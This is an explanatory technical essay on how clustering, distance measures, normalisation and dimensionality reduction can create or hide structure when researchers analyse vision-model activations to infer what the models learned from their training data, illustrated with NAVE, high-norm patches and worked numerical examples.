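# Artifacts of clustering and dimensionality reduction in studies of what vision models learned from their data

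## From activations to claims about training data

A vision model is a neural network that computes something from an image, such as a label. Each of its layers turns the image into activations, which are vectors of numbers, with one vector for the whole image or one for each patch. To find out what a model learned from its training images, researchers often cluster these activations or plot them in two dimensions, then look at what the members of each group have in common. Some of these groups reflect the network, but others are artifacts, meaning they come from the method of analysis and not from the activations. A method can also create an artifact by hiding structure that the activations do have.

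The practice has had successes, including one in medical imaging that Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) describe in *Probing clustering in neural network representations*. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the activations of a network trained on chest X-rays and found a problem that was not apparent from the labels. Among the images labeled "pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) was a large cluster of patients with chest drains. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a model that only detects drains has no diagnostic value.

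### The pipeline, with NAVE as the example

In most such studies, the researcher chooses images and a layer, extracts and normalises the activations, measures the distances between them, clusters or projects them, inspects the groups and states a conclusion. Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations (NAVE), a method that Boubekki, Fadel and Mair published in 2024 and revised in 2025, is a compact example.

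Take a photograph of a rider on a horse, 224 pixels square, and a small vision transformer, ViT-S/16. The network cuts the picture into 14 × 14 = 196 patches and holds 384 numbers for each patch at every layer. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 also produces a grid of vectors, usually a coarser grid in its deeper layers. NAVE leaves the network's weights alone and works on these grids:

1. Upsample the activations of each chosen layer to a common grid, so that every position in the picture has one vector from every layer.
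2. Scale each vector to unit length by dividing it by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A further scaling step balances layers that have different numbers of channels (entries per vector).
3. Concatenate the vectors, so that each position has one long vector.
4. Run k-means on these long vectors with a chosen cluster count, k.
5. Colour each position by its cluster, and read the coloured picture as a segmentation of the image: horse, rider, grass, sky.

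Nothing in steps 1 to 4 involves the word "horse". The names come from the person who looks at the coloured picture.

The scaling in step 2 may look like housekeeping, but it can decide which layer counts. Suppose that two layers have two channels each. At one position the layers give (3, 4) and (30, 40), and at another (4, −3) and (40, 30). The squared distance between the positions is 50 in one layer and 200 in the other, so the layer with the large numbers supplies 80% of the total. After scaling to unit length the two figures become 2 and 0.08, and the layer with the small numbers supplies 96%. In NAVE's own tests the choice mattered less than this invented case might suggest. With the last two blocks of a ResNet-50, the method's score for locating objects on one photo collection was 63.5 both with and without the normalisation and scaling. (Equal scores don't guarantee equal clusters,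 of course.)

The k-means algorithm in step 4 starts from k provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. No round of this can increase the total squared distance

$$W = \sum_i \lVert x_i - m_{c(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is a vector and $m_{c(i)}$ the centre of its cluster. The researcher sets k, and the algorithm divides the data into k groups whether or not the data have any.

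Instead of clustering, a researcher may project the activations onto a map in two or three dimensions. The oldest method, principal component analysis (PCA), uses as axes the two or three perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. The newer methods t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours close together on the map.

The meaning of a cluster depends on what each point represents. NAVE clusters patches, so a cluster is a region or a kind of region. When NAVE fits k-means to one photograph at a time with k = 5, it divides each photograph into up to five regions, and the third region of one photograph has no connection with the third region of the next. Fitting a single k-means to many images, as Boubekki and colleagues do with 200 chest X-rays, makes the clusters comparable across images. Nguyen and Kornblith cluster whole images, using one vector per image, so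 a cluster is a set of images. Such a cluster can show that the network places patients with drains together, but not that the drain is the reason. Patch clusters can point to the drain, but neighbouring patches tend to look alike anyway, so tidy connected regions are weak evidence that the network learned anything.

Supervised training adjusts a network's weights to predict the labels of its training images. The training data therefore include the labels as well as the images, and a change in either can alter the activations. Self-supervised training builds a task from the images alone. For example, DINO, which supplies several of the networks in the NAVE experiments, trains a network to give matching outputs for different crops of the same image.

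### What NAVE's authors conclude about training sets

Boubekki and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained without examples of a concept, such as a person, is unlikely to extract it, and that the concept will then be missing from NAVE's segmentations. To test this, they compared copies of ViT-S/16 trained on ImageNet (the standard collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes), STL-10 (a much smaller collection with ten classes) and chest X-rays, along with an untrained network.

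They scored each network by how well its clusters pick out objects in photographs where people had already drawn boxes around the objects. For each photograph they took the segment whose box best matched an object's box. They counted a hit when the area that the two boxes share came to more than half of the area that they cover together. They acknowledge that picking the best segment after the fact overstates performance. The hit rates, in per cent, on three photo collections were as follows, with a larger transformer from another of their comparisons in the last row:

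| Network | Training set | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | ImageNet | 68.7 | 69.5 | 64.1 |
| ViT-S/16 | STL-10 | 44.2 | 44.7 | 51.3 |
| ViT-S/16 | Chest X-rays | 42.8 | 45.1 | 42.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 44.1 | 45.3 | 48.6 |

The networks trained on STL-10 and on X-rays did about as well as the untrained one, and the authors conclude that the quality of NAVE's explanations is tied to the encoder's training. (The encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into activations.)

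The first three rows support that conclusion, at least for this architecture, but they give much less support to the hypothesis about exposure. The hit rate pools many kinds of object, so it cannot show that a network trained without persons misses persons in particular. The training sets differ in size and number of classes as well as in subject. The last row shows that moving from the small transformer to the larger one, with both trained on ImageNet, lowers the VOC07 score by 24.6 points, almost the same as the 24.5-point drop from ImageNet to STL-10. A score of 44 alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a poor training set or a larger network caused it.

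### Four claims behind one plot

Suppose that NAVE gives the rider a cluster of its own. A reader may take that one coloured picture as evidence for any of four claims:

- The grouping claim: the activations contain groups, and the algorithm found them.
- The training claim: training produced the groups.
- The data claim: a particular part of the training data, such as the photographs of people, produced them.
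- The use claim: the model uses the groups to compute its output.

A researcher can test whether activations form groups using a single set of activations, without knowing how the network was trained. Showing that training produced the groups requires a comparison with a network that lacks that training, because the images themselves can contribute to the separation. For example, a rider in a red jacket on green grass differs from the background in raw colour, and an untrained network preserves some of that difference in its activations.

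To make a claim about training data, a researcher also has to know what the data contain, and a list of classes can leave out much of that. Only a handful of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are kinds of person, such as "baseball player" and "bridegroom", but people appear in many of the other classes too. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) reports a search for faces in all 1,431,093 images of the ImageNet challenge. About 17% of the images contain a face. In 106 of the classes, more than half of the images do, and the share ranges across classes from 97.5% for bridegrooms to 0.1% for rock beauty, a saltwater fish. Deleting the classes named after kinds of person would therefore leave most of the people in the dataset. If a network trained on the remaining images still had a person cluster, that would be little evidence about whether a network can form one without being trained on images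 of people.

The use claim is about how activations lead to the output, which NAVE can't test because by design it examines only the encoder. Boubekki and colleagues do show that the clusters carry information about the classes. They trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, on the share of each image that falls in each cluster. On STL-10 the forest reached 89.5% accuracy, against 87.6% for the ResNet-50 that supplied the activations. But the ResNet-50's own output layer may combine the same activations quite differently, and the researchers had fitted the clusters class by class, so the labels had already shaped them. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that checking whether such concepts represent a model's internal computation requires a surrogate, a stand-in model that computes the output from the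 concepts. They add that the simplifications that make the surrogate readable also make it somewhat less faithful. In the chest drain example, the cluster shows that the activations separate patients with drains from the others, but not whether the diagnosis depends on the drain.

### Training-data effects as counterfactuals

The data claim compares the network that exists with one that doesn't. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) puts the question plainly: how would some measured quantity have changed had the same model been trained on a different dataset? A training-data effect, in the sense used from here on, is a difference in a model's activations that would not be there had the training data differed in a stated way. As a formula:

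$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}_r\big[B(T(D, r))\big] - \mathbb{E}_r\big[B(T(D', r))\big]$$

$D$ is the actual training set and $D'$ is the stated alternative. $T$ is the training procedure, including the architecture, and $r$ stands for its random elements, such as the starting weights and the image order. $B$ is a number the researcher computes from the activations, for example how closely the best-matching cluster overlaps the people in a fixed set of test photographs. $\mathbb{E}_r$ is the average over $r$.

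The formula has the same $T$ on both sides, which rules out comparing ViT-S with ViT-B. The ideal comparison described in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) meets this condition, because researchers remove a subset of the data and retrain under the same procedure.

Researchers have to specify $D'$ explicitly. *GUDA* (2026), which studies image generators, defines the influence of a group of training images, such as one class or artistic style, by comparing the full model with a model trained on everything except that group. But removing every photograph of a person also makes the dataset smaller, so a researcher who wants to keep its size constant would replace them with other photographs. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) makes the general point that different interventions correspond to different counterfactual questions, so two rankings of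 the most influential examples may disagree without either being wrong.

The average over $r$ is needed because two training runs on identical data give different networks. In an invented example, three networks trained with photographs of people score 0.62, 0.55 and 0.66 on $B$, and three trained without them score 0.58, 0.49 and 0.61. The averages are 0.61 and 0.56, so the effect is 0.05. A researcher who trained only one network of each kind could have found an effect anywhere from −0.06 to 0.17.

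Nguyen and Kornblith tested the effect of changing the labels while keeping the images the same. They first trained networks on 13 broad categories, each made up of four ImageNet classes, without giving the networks the finer class labels. They then clustered the images within each broad category and measured how well the clusters matched the finer classes, using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which corrects for chance. When they randomly reassigned the finer classes among the 13 categories and trained again on the same images, AMI rose substantially. They suggest that grouping unrelated things into one category pushes a network to learn separate features for each of them.

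However, the test changed along with the training. Clustering within a category now meant separating unrelated things, which is easier for any network than separating related ones. The gains tended to be largest near the end of the network, which suggests that training contributed to them. Running an untrained network on both versions would show how much of the gain comes from the easier task. NAVE also comes close to the formula when it retrains a network on X-rays with an added watermark.

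Retraining is expensive, and few people who publish a cluster plot do it. Most claims about training data therefore rest on the plot and on what the researcher happens to know about that data, so it is important to know how a plot can be misleading.

### Structure created and structure hidden

A method of analysis can create structure that the activations lack. Suppose six points are evenly spaced on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. With one cluster, the total squared distance $W$ from the points to their cluster mean is 17.5. With k = 2, k-means returns {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and $W$ falls to 4, a drop of 77%, even though no gap separates the two clusters.

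Dimensionality reduction can also hide structure in the activations. Suppose three-dimensional activations have variances of 100 and 50 along two dimensions, and along the third they form two tight groups, at −1 and +1, with a variance of about 1. The groups are unrelated to the first two dimensions. Reducing the activations to two dimensions with PCA drops the third. The resulting map retains 150/151 of the variance, or 99.3%, but the two groups overlap completely.

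Errors that hide structure are probably harder to catch, since people have little reason to re-examine a plot that shows no groups. ViT-B's low score may result from such an error. Boubekki and colleagues guess that the larger network may form spurious concepts, or may divide objects into smaller parts that NAVE fails to extract. In the second case, the activations contain structure that five clusters per image do not show, and the score of 44.1 in the table reflects the analysis at least as much as the network.

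## How the distance measure decides which images look alike

A clustering algorithm receives only the network's activations for each image and groups them by distance. A researcher who changes the distance measure, or rescales the activations beforehand, can get different groups from the same network and photographs.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between them:

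$$d_E(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_j (x_j-y_j)^2}, \qquad d_C(x,y)=1-\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $x\cdot y$ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and $\lVert x\rVert$ is the length, or norm, of $x$.

Suppose three images have activations A = (3, 4), B = (6, 8) and C = (4, 3). The Euclidean distance from A is 5 to B and 1.41 to C, so C is closer. The cosine distance from A is 0 to B, which points in the same direction, and 0.04 to C, so B is closer. Choosing cosine distance means assuming that the length of an activation carries no information about the image.

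If every vector has unit length, the two measures are closely related:

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2=\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot y=2-2\,x\cdot y=2\,d_C(x,y)$$

When image vectors are scaled to unit length, cosine similarity and Euclidean distance rank pairs of images in the same order, from most to least similar. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) concludes that the choice between them does not affect retrieval, clustering or nearest-neighbour search. This is right for methods that use only the order of the distances, but k-means also depends on the lengths of the cluster centres. A centre is the mean of its cluster's vectors, and the mean of several different unit vectors is shorter than 1. The squared distance from a vector $x$ to a centre $m$ is $1+\lVert m\rVert^2-2\,x\cdot m$, so the centre's length, which is greater for tight clusters, affects which vectors are assigned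 to it.

The choice of distance measure also changes the silhouette score, a common measure of how well separated clusters are. For a point whose average distance is $a$ to its own cluster and $b$ to the nearest other cluster, the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$, which ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose all the vectors have unit length, and every Euclidean distance is 0.9 within clusters and 1.0 between them. The score with Euclidean distance is 0.10. The corresponding cosine distances are 0.405 and 0.5, so the score for the same clusters is 0.19.

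Researchers commonly scale vectors to unit length, and this often seems to help. Nguyen and Kornblith found that it improved the match between clusters and known classes without changing the overall trend in their results.

### Centring, scaling and whitening

Centring means subtracting the mean activation from every vector. This leaves Euclidean distances the same but can greatly change cosine distances. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of 0.02. If the mean of the dataset is (10, 0), centring turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose cosine distance is 2, the largest possible.

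A researcher can also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates count equally. Whitening first rotates the activations onto their principal axes and then divides by the standard deviation along each axis, which gives them the same variance in every direction.

Whitening can recover hidden groups. In the earlier example, three-dimensional activations have variances of 100, 50 and about 1, and two tight groups lie at −1 and +1 along the third dimension. The average squared distance is 300 within a group and 304 between groups. After whitening, these averages are 4 and 8.

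But whitening also enlarges directions that contain only noise, and with few vectors it destroys all structure. Three points that are not on one line always become an equilateral triangle when whitened. In higher dimensions, whitening also makes all points equally far apart whenever there are no more points than dimensions, unless some points are exact combinations of others. The small transformer in the NAVE experiments produces 196 patch vectors of 384 numbers for one photograph. Whitening those vectors using that photograph alone would put every patch at the same distance from every other, making horse, rider and grass indistinguishable.

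### Why distances become alike in many dimensions

Let $x$ and $y$ be two independent points from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, meaning that each coordinate follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference $x_j-y_j$ in one coordinate then has variance 2, so its square has mean 2 and variance 8. Adding up $d$ independent coordinates gives

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert x-y\rVert^2=2d,\qquad \mathrm{SD}\big(\lVert x-y\rVert^2\big)=\sqrt{8d},\qquad \frac{\sqrt{8d}}{2d}=\sqrt{\frac{2}{d}}.$$

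In two dimensions the relative spread is 100%. For $d$ = 2,048, the number of channels at the end of a ResNet-50, it is about 3%. Almost every pair of points is then about 64 apart, give or take 1. This effect is called distance concentration.

Euclidean distance can hide clearly separate groups in high-dimensional data. Consider two Gaussian groups in 2,048 dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, whose centres are 10 standard deviations apart. Along the line through the centres, the groups separate almost perfectly, with about one point in 3.5 million on the wrong side of the midpoint. But the average squared distance is 4,196 between points in different groups and 4,096 between points in the same group. Typical distances are therefore 64.8 and 64.0, and the silhouette score is only about 0.01. A randomly chosen image is closer to a random image from the other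 group than to one from its own about 26% of the time.

A researcher who read the score of 0.01 as showing an absence of groups would be reporting an artifact. With enough images k-means can still find these two groups, because averaging over many points cancels the noise. (t-SNE can too, since adding a constant to every squared distance does not change its neighbour weights.)

Concentration also produces hubs, which are points that appear among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović described this in *Hubs in Space* (2010). If each of 1,000 images has a list of its ten nearest neighbours, the average image appears in ten lists. In high-dimensional data, a few images appear in far more than ten and many appear in none.

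In the Gaussian example, a point's squared length is 2,048 on average, with a standard deviation of 64. A point with a squared length of 1,920 is somewhat closer to the centre than most, and its average squared distance to the other points is 3,968 instead of 4,096. In two dimensions, a central point is also closer to the other points on average, but most of them have plenty of neighbours that are closer still. In 2,048 dimensions, all distances are nearly equal, so this small difference puts the central point in the nearest-neighbour lists of many other points. Someone who checks a group by viewing its members' nearest neighbours may therefore keep seeing the same few images, whether or not they have much in common with the rest. Centring the activations and then scaling them to unit length reduces the effect, because all points are then equally far from the centre.

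### When one coordinate dominates

The coordinates of real activations do not all have the same variance. For independent Gaussian coordinates with variances $v_j$, the relative spread of squared distance is $\sqrt{2/d_{\text{eff}}}$, where

$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_j v_j\right)^2}{\sum_j v_j^2}$$

is the effective number of dimensions. Suppose that 767 coordinates have variance 1 and one has variance 2,000. That one coordinate supplies 2,000/2,767, or 72%, of the average squared distance, and $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.9. Concentration is no longer a problem, but clusters of these activations will mostly reflect the value of a single coordinate.

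The large coordinate still dominates after each vector is scaled to unit length. If it is typically about 45 in size, two vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.72 when its sign is the same in both and about −0.72 when it differs, so cosine distance would tend to split the images by that sign. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation solves the problem by reducing the large coordinate's share of the mean squared distance to 1/768.

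Large vision models have outliers in individual feature dimensions. *DINOv3* (2025) describes such outliers appearing during the training of a self-supervised model, along with others in individual patches.

A coordinate's size may not indicate how much it should count in the distance, because training may not fix its scale. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck et al., 2024) shows that cosine similarities between learned vectors can be arbitrary even when their dot products are unique. Similar freedom can arise in a classifier. For example, two images have activations (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the model's output is the dot product of the activation with a weight vector. Multiplying the first coordinate of every activation by 10 and dividing the first weight by 10 leaves every output unchanged, but reduces the cosine distance between the two images from 1 to 0.02.

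*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* accepts this criticism for models trained with dot products, but argues that it doesn't apply if the vectors were scaled to unit length during training. A classifier's last hidden layer usually feeds an ordinary dot product, so the criticism applies there. Scaling the vectors to unit length after training doesn't help, because cosine distance already does this.

### High-norm patches and registers

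In vision transformers, whole patches can be outliers. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of patches in DINOv2, the successor to DINO, have activations roughly ten times as long as the others. They call these patches artifacts, but the outliers are a real property of the activations. In the sense used here, the artifact arises when the distance measure groups these patches together and a reader mistakes the group for part of the picture.

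High-norm activations tend to appear in uniform background, where a patch looks like its neighbours. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on individual patches to find out what they encode. The classifiers recovered a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary patches and 22.8% for high-norm patches. They identified the model of a car from a single patch with 10.8% accuracy for ordinary patches and 85.2% for high-norm patches. Darcet and colleagues infer that the network uses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A patch of sky may therefore end up far from the rest of the sky for reasons unrelated to what it shows.

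With Euclidean distance, a few long vectors can determine the clusters. Suppose 192 of a photograph's patch vectors have length 50 and the other four have length 500. Two short vectors are at most 100 apart, while a short vector and a long one are at least 450 apart. If the four long vectors point in nearly the same direction, the best k-means solution with k = 2 puts them in their own cluster, regardless of what the photograph shows.

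Cosine distance ignores differences in vector length, but patches with long (high-norm) activation vectors may still group together by direction. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) traced the high-norm patches in OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, a network trained to match images with captions, to fewer than ten neurons in a single layer. Each neuron adds a multiple of its own fixed vector to a patch's activation, so the activations of high-norm patches probably point in similar directions, even in different photographs.

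NAVE upsamples the activations before scaling them to unit length, so patches with longer activation vectors have more influence on the direction of the interpolated vectors. For example, halfway between a patch with activation vector (50, 0) and one with (0, 500), interpolation gives (25, 250), which points in almost the same direction as the second patch's vector. Scaling first would have given both patches equal weight. A transformer has the same grid at every layer, so a researcher who keeps to that grid doesn't need to upsample and avoids the problem.

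Darcet and colleagues' remedy is to train the network with a few extra input vectors, called registers, that do not correspond to any patch. The network can use these for storage, and the high-norm patches disappear. They measured the benefit with LOST, a method that finds objects by comparing patches. Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) tested NAVE on networks with and without registers in *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*. The table shows the hit rates in per cent, first without registers and then with them. DeiT-III is a transformer trained on labels.

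| Method and network | VOC07 | VOC12 | COCO20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOST, DINOv2 ViT-L | 35.3 → 55.4 | 40.2 → 60.0 | 26.9 → 42.0 |
| LOST, DeiT-III ViT-B | 11.7 → 27.1 | 13.1 → 32.7 | 10.7 → 25.1 |
| LOST, OpenCLIP ViT-B | 38.8 → 37.1 | 44.3 → 42.0 | 31.0 → 27.9 |
| NAVE, DINOv2 ViT-S | 66.0 → 66.5 | 67.1 → 66.4 | 66.2 → 65.7 |
| NAVE, DINOv2 ViT-B | 63.8 → 65.7 | 64.0 → 66.8 | 64.0 → 65.4 |

The scores are not comparable between methods, because NAVE's score uses the best segment chosen after the fact, but changes in the scores are informative. Adding registers raised the LOST scores of two networks by 14 to 20 points. OpenCLIP's scores fell slightly even though registers also removed its high-norm patches, so removing these patches does not always improve the scores.

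Registers change NAVE's scores only slightly. The larger transformer gained 1.4 to 2.8 points on the three collections, while the small one gained on one and lost on two. These results contradict Boubekki and colleagues' conclusion that registers help the small transformer more. Even the two losses are doubtful, because an appendix to the paper gives lower scores for the small transformer without registers, 66.2 on VOC12 and 65.1 on COCO20k. With those baselines, it gains less than a point on both.

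Registers matter so little here because these two networks had few high-norm patches to begin with. Darcet and colleagues found them only in DINOv2 models from ViT-L upwards. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the small and base versions are largely free of them. NAVE's scaling to unit length would also have weakened the effect. NAVE's results are therefore poor evidence about registers in general.

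Model size alone, however, does not reliably predict which models produce unusually long patch activations. Baxevanakis and colleagues measured the lengths of patch activations in 5,000 ImageNet images, and OpenCLIP's base model had a distinct second group of very long ones. A small DeiT-III model had no separate group but a long tail, with most lengths between 200 and 900 and some up to 1,400. The result also depends on which vectors are measured. In the small DINOv2 model, some patches are unusually long in the keys, the intermediate vectors a transformer uses to compare patches, but most of them are no longer outliers in the final output. Plotting the lengths before clustering takes little work and would reveal most of these cases.

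Jiang and colleagues also showed how much high-norm patches can affect a comparison between networks. They added one extra vector to the input of a trained network and moved the high activations there, without retraining. Object discovery improved by 20 points, while the accuracy of a linear ImageNet classifier on DINOv2 stayed at 86.3%. Two networks with the same training data and learned weights can therefore differ by 20 points on object discovery. Deleting the high activations instead of moving them reduced OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the network depends on their being present somewhere.

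### Simple features take up more variance

Even without outliers, some features a network has learned contribute much more to distance than others. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to compute two unrelated features of a string of 32 binary digits, with a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks computed both perfectly on new data. But a follow-up, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%. On a PCA map of that layer, the activations form two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature is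 barely visible.

The same imbalance carries over to distances, because the average squared Euclidean distance between two random activations is twice their total variance. Suppose that the total variance is 100, of which the easy feature supplies 50, the hard feature 5 and everything else 45. Suppose also that the three parts are independent and that each feature is present in half the inputs. The average squared distances are then:

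- 90 between inputs that agree on both features
- 110 between inputs that differ only in the hard feature
- 290 between inputs that differ only in the easy feature

If all distances were equal to these typical values, grouping by the easy feature would give a silhouette score of 0.42 and grouping by the hard feature 0.06. A researcher with only these scores would probably conclude that the network had learned only one feature, when it had learned both equally well. The hard feature also affects the output, since shifting activations along its direction flips the network's answer.

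Easy features take up more variance than hard ones, partly because they are easier and partly because networks usually learn them first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one, the gap in variance narrowed but did not close.

For images the direction of the bias is hard to predict. In the 2024 experiments, networks learned to name the colour, texture and shape of objects in synthetic pictures. In plain convolutional networks, colour took up the most variance, as expected, since it was the easiest feature to learn. In ResNets, shape took up the most, even though it was the slowest to learn. With three objects in each picture, and with only two possible answers per question, colour and texture took up more variance than shape in both kinds of network. Cluster plots from a ResNet and a plain network could therefore suggest that they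 had learned different things from the same pictures, even though both could name all three properties.

A feature's frequency in the training set also matters. In the binary-digit experiments, a feature present in 10% of the examples took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%, although the networks again learned both perfectly. A concept missing from NAVE's segmentations may therefore have been rare in the training set rather than absent from it. It may contribute too little to the distances to get one of the five clusters, even if the network recognises it every time.

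## How the clustering algorithm and the number of clusters shape the result

The layer, scaling and distance measure determine how far apart any two images are. Which images are grouped together then depends on the clustering algorithm and usually also on the number of clusters, k. Schubert (2022) points out in *Stop using the elbow criterion for k-means* that no definition of a cluster suits every purpose. An algorithm that works for one kind of group can split or miss another.

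### K-means always returns k groups

K-means minimises $W$, the total squared distance from the vectors to their cluster centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre, so the boundary between two clusters is a flat surface halfway between their centres. K-means works well on compact, round groups of about the same width. It does badly on long or curved groups, and on a wide group next to a narrow one, where the halfway boundary can run through the wide group.

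As with the six evenly spaced points, k-means returns k clusters whatever the data look like, which Schubert calls a false suggestion of success. Suppose the activations vary along one dimension only and follow a standard Gaussian, so that there is a single group with mean 0 and variance 1. With k = 2 the best boundary is at 0, and the mean of the upper half is

$$2\int_0^\infty x\,\frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dx=\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\approx 0.80.$$

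When k-means divides a standard normal distribution into two clusters, it cuts a single group at its densest point, 0, and places the centres at −0.80 and 0.80. Using these two centres instead of one at 0 lowers the average squared distance to the nearest centre from 1 to 0.36, a reduction of 2/π, or 64% of the variance.

The two halves will look different. If the dimension tracks brightness, one cluster contains the darker photographs and the other the brighter ones, with averages 1.6 standard deviations apart. The clusters could accurately be named "dark" and "bright", but they would not show that the network sorts photographs into two kinds.

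In $d$ dimensions with equal variance, the same cut removes only 0.64/$d$ of the total variance, or 0.17% when $d$ = 384. But in the earlier example, where one coordinate out of 768 accounts for 72% of the average squared distance, a cut along that coordinate removes 46%.

### How a rare group disappears

The cluster of chest drains among the pneumothorax images was a large one. A small group can disappear even when it is well separated. Suppose a researcher clusters 1,000 X-rays with k = 2, and 50 of them show a drain. Both groups are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and their centres are $D$ apart. The correct partition lowers $W$ by

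$$\frac{n_1 n_2}{n_1+n_2}\,D^2=\frac{950\times 50}{1{,}000}\,D^2=47.5\,D^2.$$

K-means could instead split the 1,000 images in half along a direction unrelated to drains, such as the patient's posture. By the single-Gaussian calculation, this lowers $W$ by 1,000 × 2/π ≈ 637. The correct partition therefore has a higher $W$ than this split when $47.5\,D^2<637$, or when $D$ is less than about 3.7.

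At $D$ = 3.5, the correct partition lowers $W$ by 582, which is less than the irrelevant cut does, so minimizing $W$ selects the irrelevant cut. Yet these groups barely overlap, so a boundary midway between their centres would put only 4% of each group on the wrong side.

K-means can also fail when $D$ is above 3.7, by splitting the images along the right direction but in the wrong place. At $D$ = 4, the correct partition lowers $W$ by 760, but a boundary 0.6 standard deviations from the centre of the common group lowers it by about 965. That boundary puts the 50 drain images in a cluster with about 260 others, so a random sample of 20 members will contain about three drains. At $D$ = 5, k-means recovers the drain group, with a few stray images.

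The irrelevant direction may also have more variance than the others. If its standard deviation is 3, cutting along it lowers $W$ by 5,730, and the correct partition has the lower $W$ only when $D$ exceeds 11. Since networks often give easily learned features more variance than hard ones, rare groups that differ in a hard feature are especially likely not to get their own clusters. A larger k makes it possible to separate them, but the extra clusters may just divide the common images further.

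### Ward's method and other ways of merging

Ward's method starts with every image as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union raises $W$ the least. Merging clusters $A$ and $B$, with means $m_A$ and $m_B$, raises it by

$$\Delta W=\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A+n_B}\,\lVert m_A-m_B\rVert^2.$$

The merges form a tree, which the researcher cuts at k clusters. Like k-means, Ward's method tends to produce compact, round clusters, and it merges small clusters readily because this adds little to the within-cluster sum of squares. Suppose three clusters remain in the X-ray example: the images with drains and two halves of the other images. The method merges the images with drains into one of the halves whenever $D$ is less than about 3.6.

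Merging small clusters adds little to the within-cluster variance that Ward's method tries to minimise, which may explain a result in Boubekki, Fadel and Mair's *Neuro-Activated Vision Explanations* (2024). They applied the method with k = 10 to 800 photographs of birds. One cluster covered heads, eyes, tails and long feathers, but also watermarks. They infer that the network recognises these varied parts as high-level concepts related to the bird class.

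The cluster could also be a mix of small, unrelated groups. Suppose 300 patches show eyes and 300 show watermarks, with means 0.8 apart, while two kinds of background have 30,000 patches each, with means 0.2 apart. Merging the eyes with the watermarks raises $W$ by 96, and merging the backgrounds raises it by 600. Ward's method therefore merges the eyes with the watermarks first, although their means are four times as far apart. Rerunning the analysis with k = 20 or 30 would show whether the cluster breaks up.

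Other merging rules can produce quite different clusters from the same activations. Nguyen and Kornblith compared several on the second-to-last layer of VGG-16, a convolutional network that they had trained on the 13 broad categories. They measured purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their cluster:

| Method | Rule | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | minimise $W$ | 0.368 |
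| Ward | merge where $W$ rises least | 0.368 |
| Complete linkage | merge the clusters whose farthest members are closest | 0.337 |
| Average linkage | merge the clusters with the smallest average distance | 0.324 |
| Single linkage | merge the clusters whose nearest members are closest | 0.268 |

Single linkage joins two clusters if just one pair of images across them is close. It can therefore recover a long, thin group, but it often returns one huge cluster and a few isolated images, as it probably did here. Each broad category has four finer classes with 50 validation images each, so one cluster of 197 images and three clusters of one image would have a purity of at most 0.265.

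A researcher who had used only single linkage might have concluded that the network had learned nothing about the finer classes. Even the better methods' results are modest, since four random groups of 50 would have a purity of about 0.31. Nguyen and Kornblith chose Ward's method for its purity, which is reasonable when the aim is to recover known classes, but it may not be the best method for finding unlabelled groups.

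### Algorithms for groups of other shapes

A Gaussian mixture model describes the data as a weighted sum of k bell-shaped clouds:

$$p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(x;\,m_j,S_j)$$

The fitting procedure adjusts the weights $\pi_j$, the means $m_j$ and the covariance matrices $S_j$ to make the observed activations as probable as possible. Each covariance matrix sets the width and tilt of one cloud, so the clusters can be elongated and differ in size. A group with 5% of the images can have a weight of 0.05. K-means is the limiting case in which all the clouds are round and equally wide, and their width shrinks to zero.

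This flexibility requires many parameters. In 384 dimensions, one covariance matrix has 73,920 free entries, while a single photograph supplies 196 patch vectors. Researchers therefore restrict the matrices or reduce the dimensions first, but reducing the dimensions with PCA can discard the groups, as an earlier example showed. A mixture can also split one group into several. If a group has a long tail on one side, the model may need two or three clouds to fit it, and each will look like a cluster.

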